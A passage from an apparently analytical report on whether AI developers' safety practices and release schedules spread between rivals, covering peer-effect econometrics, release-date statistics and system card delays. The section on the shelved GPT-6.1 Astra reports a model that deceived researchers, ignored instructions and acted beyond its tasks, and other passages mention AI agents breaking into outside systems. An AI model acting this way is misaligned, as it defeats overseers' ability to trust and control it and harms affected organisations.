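The term containing M is the same for every firm, so the period effect absorbs it. This leaves −S(i,t−1)/(N − 1), which is the firm's own past score, scaled down and with its sign reversed. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on how the firm's score relates to its own earlier score and contains no separate information about its rivals.

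Firms' scores do tend to persist, so a careful researcher would add the firm's own past score to the equation, with a coefficient φ. The total coefficient on that past score then becomes φ − ρ/(N − 1), and this combination is all that the data can reveal. With five firms, three quite different industries would produce the same figure:

| Persistence of a firm's own score (φ) | Reaction slope (ρ) | What the data reveal (φ − ρ/4) |
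|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In one industry, firms relax when their rivals improve; in another, they ignore their rivals; and in the third, they follow them. More years of data would not help. Given a long enough record, a researcher who left out the firm's own past score would get a slope of about −2 in all three industries, and might conclude that firms cut their safety effort by two points whenever their rivals raise theirs by one.

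Without the period effect, the regression can again include the rivals' average, but it no longer controls for shocks common to all firms. Suppose a law raises all five firms' scores by 5 points this year and another 5 next year, as they gradually comply. Each firm's rise next year will follow an equal rise among its rivals this year, so it will appear in the regression as the rivals' influence.

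Manski accepts that a lagged average can solve the reflection problem, but only if the researcher already knows how long the lag is. Among AI developers, the lag may differ between practices, since a rival might copy a section of a system card within a month but take a year to build a new safeguard. A researcher who tried lags of one, two, three and four quarters and reported the one that fitted best would be assuming what the regression was supposed to test.

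A better way around this problem is to use differences in which rivals each firm watches. If xAI watches only OpenAI, while OpenAI watches Anthropic and Google, the rivals' averages no longer follow from each firm's own score, and the algebra above does not apply. But the researcher has to know who watches whom from some source other than the scores. In Manski's analysis, someone who guesses the groups and then looks for influence in the behaviour alone "cannot be proved wrong". Records of which competitors' documents a company cites, or which companies its recruits turned down, might show how much weight to give each rival. Even then, a common shock that hits one set of rivals could be mistaken for influence among them.

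### Shocks that hit one firm

A researcher can get further with an instrument, something that changes the rivals' behaviour and can affect the firm only through that change. In *Do Peer Firms Affect Corporate Financial Policy?*, Leary and Roberts (2014) used one to test whether companies copy each other's leverage, the share of their assets that they finance with debt. Their data contain 80,279 annual observations of 9,126 listed companies in 217 industries between 1965 and 2008. The median industry has eight companies, not many more than frontier AI. But with 217 industries, controlling for a year effect common to all of them still leaves the changes specific to each industry. Leary and Roberts observe in a footnote that within one industry and one year, a peer average varies only because it leaves out the company itself, a problem that a study of a single industry can't avoid.

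They predicted each company's monthly share returns from the returns of the whole market and of the company's industry, using up to five years of earlier data. Their instrument is the part of the return that the prediction missed, which reflects good or bad news specific to that company. Removing the predicted part reduced the correlation between a company's return and the average return of the others in its industry from 0.37 to 0.02. A company whose shares do unexpectedly well tends to issue more shares and rely less on debt. If its rivals also rely less on debt a year later, without any unusual news of their own, they are probably following it.

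A one-standard-deviation rise in peers' leverage raises a company's own leverage by about 10%, a larger effect than that of any other influence in the study. Smaller and less profitable companies respond to the leaders in their industry, but the leaders don't respond to them. Companies also react to each other's reactions, which amplifies the effect of a change in, say, profitability on debt by 8% in large peer groups and by over 70% in small ones.

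Leary and Roberts worried that their measure of luck still reflected some industry-wide news, so they reran the test using the share prices of the peers' major customers, which were in other industries and did not buy from the company under study. They still found the effect. When they replaced those customers with randomly chosen companies from the customers' industries, 100 times over, the typical effect fell to about zero. However, more of these placebo tests were statistically significant than chance should produce, so the study probably somewhat overstates the significance of its results. They also checked whether companies respond to what their peers do or to the news itself. Where peers' share prices had moved but their leverage had not, companies barely changed their own leverage. This suggests that companies imitate the policy, although Leary and Roberts concede that the news might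 matter only when a change in policy accompanies it.

The counterpart for AI would be an event that changed one developer's safety practice by chance and gave its rivals no other useful information. No such event is on record. Share prices are of little help, because several frontier developers had no listed shares for most of their history, and those of Alphabet and Meta mostly reflect advertising and other businesses. Leary and Roberts explain that dramatic events are no substitute, because they also affect rivals directly. The sudden death of a chief executive affects the market for executives, and an oil spill at one company changes the rules and liabilities that all oil companies expect. The July 2026 incidents, in which developers' AI agents broke into other organizations' systems, have the same problem, because they gave every developer reason to re-examine its own agents.

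An accident that only delayed a launch, such as a fire at a data centre, seems more promising, but it would also leave rivals with one fewer competitor for a few weeks. The developer might use the delay for extra testing that it had not planned. If its rivals also tested for longer, a researcher could not tell whether they were copying it or responding to the weaker competition.

### Votes that almost went the other way

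*Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Cao, Liang and Zhan, uses close shareholder votes as a source of chance variation. Shareholders of public companies often vote on proposals that would commit the company to better environmental or social conduct. Companies that pass such a proposal by a wide margin differ in many ways from companies that reject one. But companies where a proposal passes with 50.5% of the vote should be nearly the same as companies where one fails with 49.5%, and their competitors should be nearly the same too. The paper therefore uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off and treats the side they land on as a matter of luck.

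When a proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, its competitors later adopted similar practices. Comparing these cases with narrow defeats removes the effect of most shared shocks, because a new law or a change in public opinion would affect competitors in both groups. It also removes much of the effect of what competitors might learn from the vote about investors' wishes, since 50.5% and 49.5% support reflect almost the same level of investor demand. The result is good evidence of upward contagion, though only for practices on which shareholders are evenly split.

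The published version of *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* also examines share prices around the votes. Competitors that would find it harder to catch up with the company that held the vote had significantly lower returns when the proposal passed. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that competitors adopt the practices as a strategic response to competition, and it fits Amodei's picture of a race to the top.

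Researchers have almost no votes to study at frontier developers. Alphabet and Meta hold shareholder meetings, but their founders' special shares carry so many votes that outside shareholders' proposals rarely come close to passing. At privately held companies, the board makes any such decision and doesn't publish its vote counts.

Capability thresholds are hard to use for measuring influence because developers have too much control over them. If a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain score, a researcher could compare what rivals do after a model scores just above the threshold with what they do after one scores just below. This requires a threshold and a score that the developer can't manipulate, but developers write their own thresholds, choose their own tests and use judgment in deciding whether a model has crossed. A developer reluctant to add safeguards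 could keep its model just below the threshold, and then the models on either side would no longer be comparable. Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Those thresholds could support a study of smaller companies, but the frontier developers are all far above them.

### Laxer and stricter competitors

American states enforce many federal pollution laws themselves, and a state that enforces them leniently may attract factories from its neighbours. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used annual records of how states enforced air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 to estimate whether a state's effort depended on that of the states it competed with for investment. He tested whether states reacted differently to laxer and stricter competitors, rather than looking for an accidental shock. If states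 race to the bottom, a state should cut its enforcement when its competitors are laxer than it is, because it is losing factories to them, and leave its enforcement unchanged when they are stricter.

States did respond to one another, but not in this lopsided way. Good Authority, a political science site, presented the result as a reason to doubt fears of a race to the bottom. It is equally a reason to believe that both stricter and weaker enforcement spread between states. In a doctoral thesis, Konisky combined enforcement records with a survey of state regulators and found that some states weakened their enforcement in response to economic competition while others strengthened theirs.

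*The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of enforcement of surface mining and air pollution rules and did find robust evidence of the lopsided pattern. In surface mining, the pattern was stronger during Republican presidencies. The different result could be due to the longer period or to the different programmes studied. Since sixteen years of data on fifty states did not settle the question, a few years of data on five or six AI companies are unlikely to.

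The pattern is also weaker evidence of causation than an instrument or a near-tied vote would provide. Shalizi and Thomas warn that differences between regression coefficients can't establish causation. Suppose a budget cut reaches the lax states one year and the strict states the next. The strict states will appear to become laxer in response to their competitors, and if no budget rises, no state will appear to become stricter in response to another.

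This design is the easiest of these to apply to AI developers, because they both tighten and loosen their policies. A researcher could model each developer's reaction with two slopes, one for when its rivals are laxer than it is and another for when they are stricter. But if the model weights rivals equally and includes a period effect, neither slope can be estimated separately, for the reason given earlier. The regression can at best estimate the difference between them, and only if laws, incidents and other common shocks affect strict and lax developers alike. That assumption is doubtful, because a rule requiring every developer to publish safety tests changes little for a company that already publishes them.

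A difference between the slopes would still bear on the dispute between the critics and the companies. If developers matched rivals' cuts but ignored their improvements, safety practices would weaken over time, and one company's improvements would not spread. Finding no difference would not rule out contagion, because the slope is positive in both directions in the simple race models.

### Prizes that attract more rivals

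The last design works even when a researcher doesn't know who reacted to whom. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In the paper's model, a team that could publish now weighs the benefit of improving its work against the risk that someone else will publish first. If another month would make the work 3% more valuable but carries a 5% risk of losing all the credit, the team should publish at once. If the risk is only 1%, it should wait. Important structures attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

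The Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, makes this testable because it applies objective quality measures to every structure. Hill and Stein found that structures with more scientific potential at the outset drew more competition, were completed faster and were of lower quality. They estimate the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened.

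Work on important proteins may be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to study, rather than because scientists race to publish. To separate these explanations, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of these scientists' work should fall just as much on important proteins. It fell less, which suggests that the race causes much of the drop in quality.

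Hill and Stein provide strong evidence that competition can lower quality, but they do not measure whether practices spread from one competitor to another. As in Choi and colleagues' model, competition can make everyone rush without anyone reacting to a rival.

A study of AI developers could compare launches that a company made with a rival close behind and launches that it made with a comfortable lead. Release dates are public, but there is no archive that grades the safety testing of every model on one scale, as the Protein Data Bank does for structures. The study would also lack a good comparison group of developers who don't care about being first. Universities and non-profit institutes train models, but these are well below the frontier and pose different risks. Comparing a company's flagship with its own minor models wouldn't isolate the effect of competition, because the flagship is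 usually both the most contested product and the most dangerous, and a sensible company would test it longer because of the danger.

### Asking the people who decide

Manski distinguishes three sources of evidence on influence: experiments, records of behaviour, and people's own statements about why they act as they do. He came to think that economists relied too heavily on records of behaviour and were too suspicious of statements. Statements can help identify who was paying attention to competitors. In a corporate finance survey that Leary and Roberts cite, almost a quarter of finance chiefs called their competitors' behaviour an important input into their own financing decisions, although this does not prove that they copied anyone.

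Even when one company has certainly influenced another, statements can also help show whether the second copied the first to learn from it or for some other reason. Manski gives the example of crack cocaine. If young Americans took it up in the 1980s because they saw others enjoying it, early warnings about its later effects might have prevented some of the harm, but if they took it up because it had lost its stigma, information would have made little difference. Likewise, a developer that cuts a test because it thinks a rival found the test useless might restore it on seeing contrary evidence, while one that cuts it to avoid losing customers would not.

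For AI companies, the useful statements would be those made before the outcome was known and without an audience in mind, such as board papers or planning documents that record what managers expected a rival to do. A chief executive's later claim to have led the industry, or to have had no choice but to follow it, is much weaker evidence.

### Common shocks to account for

Frontier AI offers no good instrument, so a study of developers' records will have to list common shocks and check each apparent reaction against the list.

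| Class of shock | How it can pass for contagion | What the study needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulatory deadlines | Companies rewrite or publish documents shortly before a duty begins | When each draft and final rule became public, and which companies it covers |
| Incidents | Several companies tighten the same safeguard after one failure | When each company learned of the failure |
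| New capabilities | Models reach the same danger level within months of one another | How capable each company's model was when it acted |
| New safety methods | A published technique makes a safeguard cheaper for everyone | When the technique appeared, and who already had it |
| Joint pledges and government requests | Companies that signed the same promise carry it out on the same timetable | What each company signed, and any dates in the text |
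| Money, chips and customers | A change in funding, supply or large buyers' demands alters every company's schedule | Each company's finances and main customers |
| Politics | A new government changes what all companies expect from regulators | Elections, appointments and changes of policy |
| Shared testers and ratings | An outside evaluator changes its tests, or a rater changes its questions | Scores recalculated on an unchanged scale |

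A period effect removes such a shock only if the shock moves every company by the same amount. Suppose a publication rule adds 10 points to a secretive company's score and 2 points to an open company's. With only these two companies, the period effect subtracts the average change of 6 points from each, leaving the secretive company with an apparent gain of 4 and the open company with an apparent loss of 4. Researchers therefore have to estimate how much each shock affects each company, and each estimate uses up some of their very limited data.

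A shock can also change how strongly companies react to one another. Konisky and Woods found that, in surface mining, the president's party affected how strongly states competed. If AI developers watch each other more closely when they expect little regulation, a single reaction slope estimated for the whole period since 2023 would average two or more different slopes.

Some items in the table are also ways that one developer influences another. When one developer publishes a new safeguard and four others adopt it, the publication is a common shock to the four, but it is also how the first developer influenced them. Controlling for every published method will remove this influence from the estimate, while controlling for none will credit the first developer with changes that the others were about to make anyway. Whether to control for a method depends on whether the others already had it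 when it was published, and their internal records are the best evidence of that.

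## Release dates and testing time

Arguments about whether AI companies rush one another often rest on release dates, because these are public while testing schedules are set in private. A company might launch a model early and cut tests because a rival has just launched, or delay a model because a rival delayed one. Release dates alone don't show what the company originally planned or which tests it dropped or added.

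### What counts as a release, and when

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a table of models released between February 2023 and August 2026. The table lists each model's developer, release date and score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year.

A researcher still has to decide which of these models are frontier releases. Three definitions are easy to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI:

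- Any scored model: everything in Epoch's table, including small and cheap models.
- Company best: a model that outscores everything its own developer has released before.
- Overall best: a model that outscores every earlier model from any developer.

Counting only models that set a new company best would leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored slightly higher in April. Product names don't help much either. Google sells Gemini 4 Neon as a mid-tier model, below one called Carbon, but Google says Neon ranks third among all models on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

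The choice of date can matter more than the choice of model. A separate Epoch AI table lists both the date a model was first published and the date it was released. For OpenAI's o3, these are 20 December 2024 and 16 April 2025, 117 days apart. o3 was published nine days after Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and released one day before Gemini 2.5 Flash. Epoch's two tables give three different dates for xAI's Grok-3 mini: 19 February, 9 April and 24 June 2025. A study of how rivals react should probably use the earliest date, since that is when they learn of the model. A study of testing needs the date the public could first use it.

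Restricted access adds another date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to organisations it has approved. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that an earlier Mythos reached selected organisations in the first five months of 2026. Epoch's table dates the first Fable to 9 June. In a study of general releases, a rival that reacted to Mythos in the spring would seem to have moved before Anthropic.

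### The pace from 2023 to late 2026

Releases have become much more frequent under every definition. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 flagship releases up to 16 July 2026 from seven companies, the five above plus the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. The table compares its average gaps between releases with those in Epoch's data up to 13 August 2026. Models that a company released on the same day count as one release, as do Meta's two Llama 4 models, which Epoch dates a day apart.

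| Average days between releases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto's flagships, seven companies | 38 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| Any scored model, five companies | 37 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| Company best, five companies | 52 | 26 | 20 | 15 |

Some of the speed-up comes from a growing field, because more companies produce more launches even if none of them launches more often. Segreto also measured each company separately. Anthropic's average gap between launches fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35 over the same periods. Google's gap widened in 2026.

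Both datasets are missing some releases. Segreto states that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch dates Meta's Muse Spark to 8 April 2026. Epoch's table lacks Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, and has nothing from xAI before December 2024, so it probably exaggerates how much releases have sped up since the early years.

The pace did not slow in the autumn. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made four launches in the ten days from 9 to 18 November 2026. The pace was similar in April 2025, when Grok 3, GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all came out within nine days.

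### How many close launches chance produces

With this many releases, some will fall close together even if no company pays attention to another. Suppose that five equally active companies release models independently and at a constant rate, and that the median gap between one release and the next, whoever makes it, is 11 days. That median implies a rate of (ln 2)/11, or 0.063 releases a day. A company's four rivals account for four fifths of this, or 0.050 a day. In the 14 days around one of the company's own releases, its rivals will make 0.71 releases on average, and the chance that they make none is

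e^(−0.71) = 0.49.

About half of all releases would therefore have a rival's release within a week on either side by chance alone.

The share depends on what the 11 days measure, and would be 64% if they were the mean gap. In Epoch's data, 11 days is the mean gap between all scored models in 2025, when the median gap was under seven days. From January 2025 to 13 August 2026, the median is 7 days for any scored model and 13 days for company bests, so 11 days is a reasonable middle figure but matches neither median.

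The next table uses each company's actual number of releases over those 19 months instead of assuming that all companies were equally active. The "expected" column shows how many releases would fall within seven days of a rival's release if all release dates were random.

| Definition | Releases | Median gap in days | Expected to have a close rival | Actually had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any scored model | 59 | 7 | 40 | 47 |
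| Company best | 33 | 13 | 16 | 21 |
| Overall best | 11 | 48 | 1 | 0 |

Rivals' launches cluster a little more than chance predicts under the two broader definitions, but not under the strictest. Under either broader definition, random launch dates would typically give a count three or four above or below the expected one, so 21 against an expected 16 is not a rare result.

Launches can also cluster without any company reacting to another. The calculation assumes a constant release rate, but none of the five companies released a scored model between 17 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, or between 7 August and 19 September 2025. Gaps like these, whatever their cause, leave the other launches closer together. Google also tends to release models at its developer conference, which is why the table has a new Gemini on 14 May 2024, 20 May 2025 and 19 May 2026. A permutation test, which compares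 the real pattern with many reshuffled ones, would give a better benchmark. A researcher could repeatedly shift each company's whole calendar forwards or backwards by a random number of days, which preserves the spacing between its own releases, and count the close launches each time. This test would still not account for holidays that all the companies share.

### What a self-exciting model adds

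Counting close pairs ignores which company moved first. A Hawkes model, which seismologists use to describe aftershocks, takes order and delay into account. It is called self-exciting because each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. For one company, the rate of releases at time t is

μ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − s)),

where the sum runs over every earlier release by a rival, at time s. The background rate μ is how often the company would release models if its rivals released nothing. The number α is how many extra releases one rival launch provokes from this company on average, and 1/β is the average delay before they come. A researcher looks for the values that make the actual dates most probable. If the best value of α is close to zero, the dates provide no sign of a reaction.

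Suppose each of five companies has a background rate of one release every 60 days, and each launch provokes 0.05 extra launches from each of its four rivals, with an average delay of ten days. Every launch then leads to 0.2 others, so a fifth of all launches are reactions. That would be an important fact about the industry, but a company's chance of releasing something in the week after a rival's launch would rise only from 11% to 13%, which no one could detect from OpenAI's eight company-best releases in 19 months.

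Those eight releases show the kind of pattern a Hawkes model is used to detect. Four came one to seven days after a rival's company best, and none came one to seven days before one. By chance, about two would fall on each side. OpenAI may wait for its rivals and then respond, but we should expect to find a pattern like this by luck when checking five companies in both directions. Most of the imbalance also disappears when every scored model is counted. OpenAI then has 16 releases, of which eight closely followed a rival's and six closely preceded one.

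A Hawkes model also poorly describes how companies would probably react to a rival's launch. A launch takes months to prepare, so a company that wants to answer a rival will usually move an existing date. The model assumes that a reaction adds a launch, but bringing one forward leaves a gap later. Companies can also react before the rival launches. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference, whose date was public well in advance. If OpenAI chose that day to draw attention away from Google, the model would wrongly treat Google's launch as a reaction to OpenAI's.

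A model in which each company reacts differently to each of the others has 20 values of α, five background rates and at least one delay, which is too many to estimate from 33 or 59 releases. Using a single α for all companies makes the estimate feasible but rules out differences such as laggards reacting more strongly than leaders. In either version, seasonal changes in the background rate can look like excitation.

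### Two launches on one day, and one three weeks later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, 5 February 2026. This was the only same-day pair from rival companies among the 33 company-best releases, and chance alone could explain it. If the releases had fallen on random dates, there would be 0.7 such pairs on average, or about one if companies avoid weekends. Even if one company did hurry its release to spoil the other's launch, it may have moved the date by only a day, which would hardly affect months of testing. To learn more, an investigator would need both companies' planned dates from a few weeks earlier.

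OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 is a stronger candidate for a release hurried by a rival. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost three points higher on Epoch's index than any model OpenAI had released. That lead equaled roughly ten weeks of progress at the recent rate, so OpenAI had a clear motive to hurry. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, and the Pro version took back the lead. Only 28 days had passed since GPT-5.1, which had come 98 days after GPT-5.

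OpenAI could hardly have trained a new frontier model in 23 days, so any reaction would have meant releasing a nearly finished one early. The short interval doesn't prove that OpenAI reacted, either. It took only 28 days between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 in early 2026, when Google's newest model had not overtaken it. Given how often OpenAI set a new company best in this period, the chance that it would do so within 23 days of any particular date was about one in four. Gemini 3 may well have affected the timing of GPT-5.2, but the dates don't show by how many days, or whether OpenAI cut any tests to release it sooner.

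### After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, by contrast, OpenAI publicly cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October as the follow-up to GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI made the decision after internal tests in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. OpenAI gave a milder explanation in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

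Rivals should have slowed down if restraint spreads, or hurried to use the gap if competition works mainly by rewarding whoever is in the market. Google, at least, did not slow down. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October, according to Free Press Journal, and had released four Gemini 4 models by 18 November. That is about one every 16 days, compared with about one every 35 days between February and August in Epoch's table. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks on 12 November, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed six days later. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

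This is weak evidence that Google sped up because of OpenAI. Argon came out only days after the news about GPT-6.1, too soon for Google to have built or tested it in response. Companies also tend to release models from the same family close together, and OpenAI had followed GPT-6 Astra with two smaller GPT-6 models within three weeks. The evidence that restraint did not spread is not much stronger. Models released in October and November began training well before OpenAI's decision, and if a rival responded by adding safeguards or slowing its next training run, its release dates would not change until 2027.

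OpenAI's pause in releases was short. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the next version on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 would have appeared, depending on its planned date in October. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore changed what OpenAI released as well as when. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training its most capable systems in the meantime and resumed after cutting off their internet access. Bloomberg also notes that the GPT-6.2 launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. A count of launches would show the shelving as a gap of about ten weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, no longer than several earlier gaps between OpenAI's releases that had nothing to do with safety.

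### Why faster releases need not mean less testing

The interval between launches measures how often a company finishes a model. Testing time runs from the day testers receive a model to the day the public does, and a company can test several models at once. The average number under test is

(testing time per model) / (interval between launches).

If Anthropic had tested every model for eight weeks, then given the gaps between releases that Segreto reports, it would have had a model in testing about half the time in 2024 and about two at any moment in 2026. Launches would have become four times as frequent with no cut in testing time, provided the company had roughly four times the testing capacity.

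Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Twelve days later it released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, which scored almost five points higher on Epoch's index. Anthropic's testing of the two models must have overlapped, unless it tested Fable 5 for less than two weeks.

Some releases may also need less new testing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than one point above Opus 4.6, well within the margin of error, and a developer might reasonably reuse much of its earlier analysis when the change is this small. Segreto attributes part of the recent speed-up to a one-time change, when companies stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship and began releasing them in small increments. Better automated tests also save time.

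Testing can also get worse while its length stays the same, for example if the same staff cover twice as many models in the same eight weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, has sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement evaluations, and on "blocker deception". Readers can use a list of tests like this to compare what a company examined from one model to the next, but it doesn't show how many people did the work or how long they had.

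### Reports of shorter testing

The best-known evidence on testing time comes from journalists' interviews with people inside or close to OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet the model's May launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, shortly before o3 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, whereas one GPT-4 tester had been given six months. The newspaper's sources linked the change to pressure to keep up with competitors, while OpenAI credited more efficient methods, including automated tests.

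Both explanations could be right, and the reports aren't enough to establish how much each contributed. They concern a single company and rely largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances. But they do provide information about testing time that release dates cannot. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, so an outsider who knew only those two dates might have assumed that testers had the model for that whole period.

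EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, an online research summary, includes the much broader claim that competition has cut safety evaluation time by 40–60% across the major AI companies since 2023. It puts the claim in quotation marks and attributes it to RAND, an American policy research organisation, but gives no title, author or date, so readers cannot trace it to a RAND publication. The summary names a RAND analysis of the race as a prisoner's dilemma elsewhere, but does not cite it as the source of the figure.

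The summary's supporting numbers have problems too. One table compares 2020–2022 with 2023–2024 and reports that initial safety evaluation fell from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses) from 8–12 weeks to 2–4, and external review from 6–8 weeks to 1–2. The only source it cites for these figures is an "existing knowledge base page". It lists reductions of 68% to 87%, but some don't match the weeks beside them. For example, a fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 is about 63–67%, not 68–70%. The summary then says that RAND's 40–60% corroborates these figures, although the two ranges don't overlap. The 2020–2022 baseline is also doubtful, because the major companies released few flagship models in those years. OpenAI took almost three years to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Without a document that explains which companies and models the estimate covers, the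 40–60% figure should not count as evidence of any cut in testing time.

### Attributing a delay to its cause

GovAI's study of Europe is an example of better evidence about timing. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each US release date with the dates in the EU and the UK. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU and 7% in the UK.

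The American release date is an estimate of when the company would have released the model in Europe without the local obstacle. By then the model was finished, the company had completed the tests it required for an American launch, and the same rivals were in the market. A later European date must therefore have a cause specific to Europe, such as a law, a language or a shortage of computing capacity there. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely cause of 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and nine to other causes such as computing capacity, language support and unfinished products.

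Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but delays were more common in the EU. GovAI attributes this to tougher enforcement there and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Its judgments about individual cases are uncertain because companies may blame a regulator when a product isn't ready, and the study has not been formally peer reviewed. Release dates can also overstate a delay. Claude 3 Opus reached Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days after its American launch, but European software developers could build products with it from the first day.

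Researchers studying contagion can't copy this design directly, because every large market contains the rivals whose influence they want to measure. They could borrow the practice of recording, for every change of date, the original plan, the actual date, the company's stated reason and any evidence for a different reason. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be easy to record, since OpenAI gave a reason and the planned month became public. Early launches are harder to document, because a company that releases a model in December rarely reveals that it had planned the release for January. Public records will therefore include a larger share of the delays, which could reflect upward contagion, than of the early launches, which could reflect a race to the bottom.

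## The timing and content of system cards

Outsiders can learn slightly more from system cards than from release dates, because they can see when a company publishes a card late or not at all. The publication lag is the number of days from a model's public availability to the publication of its system card, and it is negative when the card comes first. If late publication spreads between companies, a rival's late card should make a company's next card later than it would otherwise have been.

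### Where to start and stop the count

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview on 25 March 2025 and published a six-page model card about three weeks later, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). A fuller report followed on 27 June, 94 days after the preview. Google had promised in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. It still labelled the model a preview on 9 May, so by that rule the fuller report came at most seven weeks late.

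In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition is also better for a study of contagion, because from that moment the public can use the model and rivals can see that it has no card. The study should measure the delay from then until the first document that reports safety tests of that particular model, and record later, fuller versions in a separate column.

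Developers also use and test models internally before release, which can cause harm too. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the OpenAI models that breached the company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were being tested at the time. A second count, starting from the first internal use, would cover this period, but companies seldom publish that date. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra has no public date at all, and a dataset of released models would omit it even though it is one of the clearest cases of restraint.

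It can also be unclear which model a card describes. On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, and its score on one reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, whose existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher, writing for the watchdog group the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, the card came seven days after the model went into use. If Google's account is right, the upgrade needed no new card under Google's reading of its own rules.

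The dates on company websites can also mislead. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's own list, dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card to 27 June 2025, the day Google last updated it. A researcher who relied on the list would miss the April card and record a lag more than four times the actual one. Archived copies of the pages would usually show when a card first appeared.

### Models that have no card yet

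A model without a card has no lag to record, but leaving it out would remove the most secretive releases and make developers look quicker to publish than they are. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, can include these models by treating the number of days each has gone without a card as its minimum lag. Statisticians call such observations censored.

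Take five releases as they stood on 17 July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had put out Grok 4 without a card. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had received cards on launch day, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had received one after about 21 days. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had gone 94 days without one, and Grok 4 had gone eight. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, looks at each day on which a card appears and works out what share of the models still waiting remain without one. On launch day, two of the five models get a card, which leaves 3/5. Grok 4 drops out of the calculation after day eight, because nobody yet knows what will happen to it. On day 21, one of the two remaining models gets a card, so the estimated share with no card after three weeks is

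3/5 × 1/2 = 0.3.

A researcher who excluded the two models without cards would instead conclude that every model gets a card within three weeks, with an average lag of seven days.

The estimate assumes that Grok 4 had the same chance of later getting a card as the models that researchers could follow for longer. It also treats GPT-4.1 as a model that might still get a card, although OpenAI had said that it would not. A "cure model", another medical method, handles such cases better by separately estimating the share of models that never get a card and the delay for the rest.

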